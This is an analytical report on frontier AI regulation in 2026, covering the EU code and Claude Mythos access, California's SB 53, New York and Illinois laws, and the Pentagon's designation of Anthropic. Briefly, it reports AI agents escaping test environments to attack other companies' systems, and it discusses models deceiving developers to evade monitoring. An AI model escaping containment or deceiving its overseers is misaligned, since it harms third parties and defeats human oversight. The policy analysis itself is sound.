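In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations. Anthropic named 12 American technology companies as the main partners and left about 40 other organisations unnamed, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. UK AISI tested the model and published its assessment within about a week of the announcement. The institute found a significant advance in hacking ability, but could not say whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

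Much less was public about the European side. The AI Office, which has legal powers as a regulator, was in regular contact with Anthropic under the code, but it would not say whether those talks covered Mythos or whether it had access to the model. Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had filed a model report. It may not have had to, because the deadline depends on when a model goes on the European market, and a preview for a few dozen selected organisations may not count. The public instead learned about the riskiest model of the day from a British institute with no regulation to enforce.

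European officials then tried to negotiate access. OpenAI had already given the EU its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May, and in late May Anthropic proposed access to Mythos for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that Anthropic told the Commission it needed US government permission. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American export order in June then shut ENISA out, while some early testers, including Cisco, kept access to the preview.

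ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September but did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). UK AISI reportedly did not get Mythos 5.1 either. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The breakthrough came five weeks after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, which may have influenced Anthropic. But the US government had also relaxed its restrictions in the meantime, and that seems at least as good an explanation. The Commission credited "constructive engagement" and did not mention any formal demand.

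Mythos is also the clearest case of a frontier model reaching Europe late, but the code did not cause the delay. Anthropic limited the model everywhere because of its capabilities, and American export policy accounts for much of the later delay. Google's warning that European rules would slow deployment may yet prove right, but no clear example has emerged of a developer withholding a model from Europe because of the code.

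### Has the code made developers less open?

A developer that must write a long confidential report might decide to publish less. If so, system cards should have become less detailed after August 2025, mainly those from signatories.

The evidence on whether the code has changed what developers disclose is weak. The 2025 fall in the Foundation Model Transparency Index proves little, since the code had applied for only a few months. OpenAI listed system cards for major releases among its continuing practices in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), which it published two days before enforcement began. Companies have a strong incentive to present themselves well just before enforcement, but readers can check whether the cards exist.

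The code has also helped produce at least one new public document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the public summary of the framework that the code requires and the framework that California law requires. OpenAI appears to have published it in response to these requirements, since it wrote the document to fit them and names them in the text. Because the document serves both sets of rules, nobody can say how much of it is due to the European code.

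Some information goes only to particular readers. According to OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page, European customers must use a form to request the documentation that the Act requires for OpenAI's models. The code creates a confidential channel for reporting incidents but does not require developers to tell the public. Yet in the Hugging Face case, if Benifei was right, the public found out no later than the regulator did.

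So far, the code seems to have increased confidential disclosure to the regulator without visibly reducing what frontier developers publish. But much of what they publish is still voluntary under European law. The risk is that a company under commercial pressure could publish less and truthfully tell critics that the regulator has the full version.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

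The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler described supervision before August as very cooperative and took the requests as a sign that the office now expected companies to have their documents ready.

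In one set of requests, the Commission asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It has not named the recipients, though Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Meta received tougher questions than the companies that signed the code. That comparison would be the best test of whether signing leads to lighter treatment.

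The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. The regulator could push these companies to tell the public more because Article 53 requires publication without the "if necessary" condition that weakens the safety chapter.

Requests for information are an early step. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can eventually impose a fine. There was no public sign of an evaluation or a fine by early December 2026.

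The office has limited capacity to go further. It had 145 staff in July, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The code's drafters had wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget, and can consult a panel of 60 independent experts.

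Fear of reprisal may affect the regulator too. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Researchers and campaigners still urged the Commission to use its new AI powers confidently. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind that appeal, argued that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. Four months in, the Commission's restraint could reflect caution about Washington or the normal pace of an investigation by a small office.

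### How much legal certainty signatories get

The code partly supports Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty. Signatories must often adopt "at least the state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice, so the standard rises whenever research advances. They also set their own thresholds for acceptable risk and must then persuade the AI Office that these are sensible. Even full adherence is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has complied with the Act.

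The Commission replies that signatories get more certainty and less paperwork than companies that prove compliance in some other way. This is convincing on procedure, because a signatory knows that it has five days to report a cyberattack and what its model report must contain, while Meta has to work out its own answers and defend them. The reply is less convincing on how much risk is acceptable, because neither Meta nor a signatory can be sure what the AI Office will tolerate until it rules on a real case.

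Meta's other objection, that the code goes beyond the Act, is harder to judge. The Act requires developers to evaluate their models but doesn't specify 20 business days or five random samples. The drafters could argue that these details only make a general duty concrete, while Meta could argue that they are new duties. Because the code is voluntary, Meta was free not to sign it, and it will find out whether it was right if the AI Office ever challenges its methods.

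The burden of complying with the code depends on the size of the company. OpenAI and Google already had safety teams, system cards and outside testers, so much of the work was familiar. A smaller developer that crosses the 10^25 threshold would have to start from scratch. The code lets small and medium-sized companies file less detailed model reports and ask the AI Office for help, but a company can outgrow that category well before it has a safety team like Google's.

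## State disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

California makes the largest frontier developers publish a full safety framework, whereas the European code calls for a summary at most. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer does not need the state's permission to train or release a model, but it must publish certain documents, report certain incidents and keep the promises in its own framework.

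In 2024 the legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have made the largest developers accept outside safety audits, build a way to shut their models down and face clearer liability for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts. SB 53 was meant to carry out their recommendations. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch". John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

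### What developers must publish

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the act, which defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A *large* frontier developer must also have had revenue above $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

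The computing threshold is ten times the European one. Only a handful of models had crossed it by mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, though analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Because of the revenue test, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell would have to publish basic facts about a model and report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. It would also be exempt from the act's fines, which cover only large developers.

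A large developer's framework must address ten topics. They include how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce the risk, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles a model that evades oversight inside the company. The company must describe its approach to each topic, but the act sets no minimum standard for the approach. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

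Every frontier developer must also publish a *transparency report* by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can meet the requirement with a system card that contains all this, so a company that already published good system cards had little new to write.

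A large developer could comply with SB 53 while truthfully reporting that no outsider had tested its model, so the act does less for pre-release testing than the European code. But it may apply to restricted releases sooner. Under the act, a developer deploys a model by making it available to any third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview would probably count as deployment, though it may not have under European law.

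Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The act does not assign any official to routinely compare the two versions, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

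### What only the state sees

Developers give some information only to California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, a large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, though it can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. These summaries could matter a great deal because developers often use their strongest models internally first, and no transparency report is due until release.

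Developers must also report a *critical safety incident* to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
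- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The act defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

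If nobody has been harmed, California requires developers to report an incident only when it involves deception. A developer would not have to report the theft of its model's weights to the state unless someone was hurt as a result. The European code calls for a report of the same theft within five days.

Attacks by AI agents in 2026 exposed this gap. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) recounts how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' systems. Nobody reported deaths or a billion dollars of damage, so the developers would have had to report the attacks only if their models had deceived them in the way the fourth category describes. Attacking another company's systems may not count as deceiving the developer. Campaigners want California to lower the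 reporting threshold to cover such attacks.

The act exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so even the reports that developers file stay out of public view. The legislature justified the exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The office may share reports with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. From January 2027 it must also produce an annual report, but only with anonymous, aggregated information. Because so few companies meet the threshold, the office may have to omit much of what it knows to keep them anonymous. Through 2026 the act did not require the office to publish even the number of reports it received, so outsiders could not tell whether no incidents had occurred or developers had failed to report them.

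The office was also slow to set up its system. In early 2026 it had only contact details on its website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an article for in-house lawyers. The article also warned that the 15 days start when a developer "discovers" an incident, but the act never defines "discover". A developer that investigates slowly might argue that it has not discovered anything yet.

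Employees are the main check on a developer that hides an incident. A company may not punish a *covered employee* for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable superior about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the employee who made the report. If the employee shows in court that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

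This should make hidden incidents more likely to come out, which in the earlier arithmetic makes disclosure more attractive. But the new protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The new protection also doesn't extend to employees who take their concerns to a journalist. The attorney general's annual report on whistleblower disclosures, which also begins in 2027, will be anonymized too.

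### How New York and Illinois differ

New York and Illinois adopted California's thresholds and much of its wording. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it closer to SB 53. Illinois followed in July with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The main differences, most of them from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), are these:

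| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Supervising office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Incident with imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
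| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Registration | Not required | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If staff saw strong signs on 1 March that a model had deceived its monitors, and confirmed it on 10 March, the Illinois report would probably be due by 4 March. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on 10 March and had until 25 March. Since the laws apply to developers wherever they are based, a company that sells in all three states will probably work to the shortest deadline. Faster reports won't help with the hacking incidents, though, because Illinois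 copied California's four categories.

New York's office may be the most powerful of the three. It can write rules as well as enforce them, and it will assess large developers and issue annual reports, according to Government Technology. A financial regulator, unlike a disaster agency, is also used to supervising companies continuously.

New York and Illinois come close to licensing in one respect. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless the developer has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. New York has a similar ban, according to a PolicyRisk summary. The federal definition of a licence, which includes registrations, might cover such a scheme if a federal agency ran it.

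Registration would give officials little leverage. The Illinois statement lists the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, but nothing about whether its models are safe. The bill has no procedure for rejecting a company whose model seems dangerous. A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, and *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law, 2026) gives the same daily penalty for New York. However, the Illinois agency designs the form and could ask for more information, and New York's office might be able to do the same under its rule-making power. If officials could refuse a registration because of the contents of a safety framework, it would be a licence in the ordinary sense.

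### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a fine from a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", but it sets no fine for writing a weak framework.

A large developer might promise outsiders 20 days to test every new model before release, then cut the test to ten days after a rival launches a better product. It would have broken its framework and could owe up to $1 million. A second large developer that promised only to "consider outside testing where appropriate" could consider it, decide against it and release its model without any, while still complying with its framework. The first developer would have given its customers more safety, but only it could be punished. That would give its lawyers a reason to prefer a vaguer promise in the next version of the framework.

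The act's wording makes the problem a little worse. A company that makes a false statement about its framework can argue in its defence that it acted reasonably and in good faith, but the act provides no such defence for breaking the framework, although the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

The fine is probably too small to explain much of the vague wording by itself. Even the smallest developer covered, with annual revenue of $500 million, takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine for one violation. The EU could fine a company of that size up to €15 million. The lawsuit, which only the attorney general can bring, is a greater threat than the fine because a public finding that a developer had broken its safety promises could drive away customers and help other people sue it. Vague wording protects the developer against all of these risks and has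 no downside for it.

Developers also have two reasons to make or keep firm commitments. A developer that materially weakens an existing promise must publish and justify the change, so critics can compare the versions. That should deter a company with a strong framework from severely weakening it, but not a company writing its first framework, which can start with weak promises. Customers and employees may also prefer a developer with firm commitments, which is presumably one reason several companies made them before any law existed.

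OpenAI and Anthropic are the obvious companies to check, because both had detailed safety policies before the act. OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, on the day the Illinois House unanimously passed its bill. It designed the document to fit all three state laws and also uses it as its public summary for the EU. California had by then required OpenAI to have such a framework for almost five months, though the Mondaq article on Illinois calls it voluntary. OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois bill, including its audits. Like CBS with the family hour, OpenAI may welcome a requirement that its competitors must also meet.

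Before 2026, a developer's public safety policy stated its intentions and could be as ambitious as the company liked. A company can now keep such a policy alongside a separate framework written to comply with a statute, and put its firm promises in the policy and its flexible ones in the framework. If it broke a promise that appears only in the policy, the attorney general could not fine it for breaching its framework and would have to show that the policy was misleading.

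Developers have made more public promises in at least one area. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside monitoring of AI companies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI said they would commit to it, according to Jefferson Public Radio. This is evidence that SB 53 has not made developers more cautious about promises in general, but it is weaker evidence about their frameworks. A pledge to reporters becomes enforceable as a framework commitment only when the company writes it into the framework, with details such as who the monitors are and what they may see.

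If the incentive affects how developers write their frameworks, those published around January 2026 would change "we will" to "we may" and drop fixed numbers of days, and these changes would be more common among large developers than among companies below the revenue threshold. Even then, the law might not be the cause, because developers also loosen promises when rivals overtake them or when a test they relied on stops being useful.

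### What an audit can check

The Illinois audits will make it easier to find out when a developer has broken the promises in its framework. At present, outsiders can only compare those promises with what the developer disclosed in its system card. From 2028, an independent auditor will have access to everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted documents. The auditor must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, which include following the framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

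To keep the auditor honest, the rules forbid either side to have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and may forbid it to copy documents and require it to work on the developer's premises. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified candidates, since financial auditors may know little about AI safety and safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits.

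Audits could also give developers more reason to promise less. An ambitious framework is riskier for a developer that expects to be caught breaking it. Because the auditor has no duty to judge whether the framework is good enough, a company that promises almost nothing could receive a clean report every year. Customers might find that report more reassuring than one for a rival that promised a lot and fell slightly short.

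The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, tries to address this. According to Amuse on X's opinion newsletter *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the bill would make the very largest developers hire licensed assessors to judge whether their frameworks, if followed as written, would keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A weak framework would then fail even if the company followed it fully. The newsletter warns that a few approved assessors could become a bottleneck, so that a company waiting for one would in effect be waiting for permission. Congress had not passed this or any comparable bill by late November 2026, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

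### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the fullest study of SB 53 so far. It describes the act as a way out of a dilemma for lawmakers, who may fix bad rules in place if they act early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The act produces evidence in the meantime. It relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose their reasoning, and it gives officials some means to check what the companies say.

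The study describes the act as a first step and argues that California must still strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The state also has yet to decide how detailed a framework must be. That decision affects the incentive to promise less, because requiring specific commitments would leave less room for qualifiers such as "where appropriate". Some of the people who worked on the study have since joined organisations it concerns: one writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. They know the subject well, though readers may want to keep those moves in mind.

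It is harder to say whether SB 53 has made developers more open overall. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index covers the period before the act took effect, so it can serve only as a baseline. A later edition may show little change even if every developer complies, because the index also covers training data and customers' use, and SB 53 requires little disclosure about either. The major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, so the act's effect on publication should mainly be to make companies that had published little publish more, and to keep the others publishing when they would rather stop.

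Newsom has moved back towards the bill he vetoed. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including outside evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of safety frameworks, a way to shut models down, and incident reports on "a range of loss-of-control incidents". He had already signed two laws that year to register outside evaluators and set standards for them, but neither requires developers to hire one. The state published its recommendations on 18 November (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). They propose safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, which would take California well beyond disclosure if the legislature agreed.

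The federal government can limit these disclosure requirements. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If such a contract required secrecy about a model, the developer might not have to publish what SB 53 would otherwise require. The Office of Emergency Services may also let developers follow an equally strict federal reporting rule instead of California's, even if that rule does not require reports to California.

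## The Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic

A government that buys a lot of AI can set conditions through its contracts, much as a regulator does through licences. In January 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, required all its AI contracts to let it use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two such uses. The Pentagon then banned the company's products from its own work and tried to stop all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

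### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used a version called Claude Gov, on looser terms than commercial customers get. Those terms allowed it to use the model for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model would pick a target and launch the strike.

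The Pentagon at first seemed content with Anthropic's restrictions. It gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two.

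Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, based both refusals partly on how the company had trained and tested Claude. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to operate weapons by itself, and that in surveillance work it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also thought lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible, so a promise to follow existing law would not protect people much.

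Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media.

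### What the designation does to other customers

Hegseth's post barred any company that does business with the US military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". A shipbuilder with one navy contract would have had to stop using Claude even in its payroll department. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this.

The formal designation, which Hegseth signed on 3 March, is narrower. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told contractors not to use them in Pentagon work. A shipbuilder with Pentagon contracts may still use Claude to design a ferry for a private buyer, but not to design a warship.

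In practice, it is hard to tell which uses of Anthropic's products the ban covers. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that the standard clause forbids using a banned product "as part of the performance of the contract", and asks whether this covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports the work. Contractors have also received requests to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products. Some may find it simpler to drop Claude entirely, even for uses the ban doesn't cover.

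Within weeks, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

Anthropic's losses may have been smaller than it feared, since its valuation reportedly passed $900 billion after the exclusion. But that growth is only weak evidence of what the measures would have done if they had stayed in force, because a court suspended most of them on 26 March.

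The designation limits other companies' purchases as well as the Pentagon's own, whereas an ordinary customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can only stop buying from it. This limit on other companies is the part of the designation most like the withdrawal of a licence. The designation is still much weaker than a ban on releasing models, because Anthropic can sell Claude to anyone for work outside the Pentagon's contracts.

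### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Section 4713, from a 2018 supply-chain act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
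| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
| Status in late November | Struck down | In force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert attacks, while Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The government's rationale rested entirely on a four-page memo by Pentagon official Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government's lawyers abandoned the claim. They argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same. She also found that the Pentagon had failed to follow the statute's procedures and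 had denied Anthropic a hearing before punishing it.

In the other case, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation during its review. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

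The final ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas held that a supplier can manipulate a product without a bad motive, and that Anthropic does so when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. He had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other statute.

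Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive, as the words around it do, and warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced a restriction the government disliked. According to the National Law Review, for example, a company that can cut off its software when a customer doesn't pay might now count as a supply-chain risk.

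As a result, the Pentagon and its contractors must still keep Claude out of the department's work. Lin's permanent injunction protects Anthropic from the broader measures, and civilian agencies may use Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would agree, because it had reversed three major panel rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

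### A reliable supplier or a punished critic

The government says it was choosing a dependable supplier. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

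The Pentagon had some evidence for this worry. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call the company for permission when they needed an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation, although Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. A commander could reasonably not want to depend on calling a supplier during an operation.

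Anthropic answered that the Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude, an argument its lawyer made to the appeals judges in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. The government's best reply is that Claude could still reach the Pentagon through a subcontractor, though Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with that.

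Lin also doubted that officials feared Anthropic. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national defence, and the day after the designation Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Both facts are strong evidence against a fear of sabotage, but weaker evidence against the version of the argument that won in Washington, because a government may badly want a product and still object to the limits its maker has put on it.

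The two courts disagreed on whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage in which Judge Katsas found no causal connection. He reasoned that Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and Amodei had published a long essay on the subject in January, yet the Pentagon kept negotiating until the company refused the clause. Judge Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the timeline, because the restrictions had been in place for two years and nobody at the Pentagon had called them a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers.

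Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's view, since Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept the clause and did not ask it to keep quiet. Michael's memo supports Lin's view. Michael wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and that Anthropic then began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", so publicity probably played some part. But given Hegseth's threat, the Pentagon might well have designated a company that refused in private.

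If Katsas is right, another developer can avoid designation by accepting the clause, however much it criticises the government. If Lin is right, it may be able to refuse the clause as long as it does so quietly.

### OpenAI's contract and the terms for everyone else

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" for the company's models. In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei called it "safety theater" and accused both of lying about the deal. He was writing about a rival that had just won business his company had lost, so his description isn't good evidence of what the contract says.

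On 9 January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. If officials followed the order, OpenAI's contract contains the clause, and any safety layer has to work within it. This is an inference, but it fits Hegseth's remark to Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

The clause would make a published usage policy a less reliable guide to what a developer allows, because the developer could forbid a use to all its ordinary customers and still have to allow it to the military. Anthropic's policy was already a poor guide, since its terms for the Pentagon permitted things that its commercial terms did not. The clause would widen the gap between public and military terms for any developer whose public policy is stricter than the law.

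The government could also use contracts to get information from developers. A Senate bill would address incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Any reporting duty would have to account for what suppliers can see. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, so it might learn of a failure in military use only if the Pentagon disclosed it.

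### What changed in developers' conduct

The best documented change came before the designation, when Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions on military use. It did so while negotiating a contract, so it appears to have been responding to a formal condition rather than to fear of reprisal. After the designation, Anthropic kept its last two restrictions and continued to criticise the government in court and in public.

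The evidence that other people became more cautious is mostly predictions. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate. *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported that the September ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Lin accepted that the measures would chill speech but gave no example of a developer that had withdrawn a statement or rewritten its published use restrictions.

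Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in appeals court briefs, but only in a personal capacity, and no rival frontier developer appears under its own name in the court's list of supporters. Fear of the Pentagon could explain the companies' absence, but so could reluctance to help a competitor, and trade associations often speak for companies in such cases.

The ruling may do more to discourage candour about how models work. The D.C. Circuit relied on Anthropic's own account of how it trains Claude to follow a written constitution, and began one of its main points with "As Anthropic admits". It also counted occasions when Claude had refused government requests. In one well-documented case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic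 Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reported that in November the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute cited the company's warnings about the dangers of frontier AI as a reason to let the ruling stand.

A developer's lawyer might now suggest saying less about what its models will refuse to do, at least if the developer hopes to sell to the Pentagon. In the earlier arithmetic, candour has raised q, the chance of losing permission after disclosure. There is no documented case of a developer cutting a system card for this reason.

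Testing for military customers doesn't seem to have changed. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies already tested each new Claude model before approving it, using prompts that imitated real tasks, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised those tests. Anthropic had concluded from its own testing that Claude was not ready for autonomous weapons, and had written that conclusion into its contract. A developer that accepts the "any lawful use" clause can still run the same tests and warn the Pentagon about the results, but it can no longer forbid that use.

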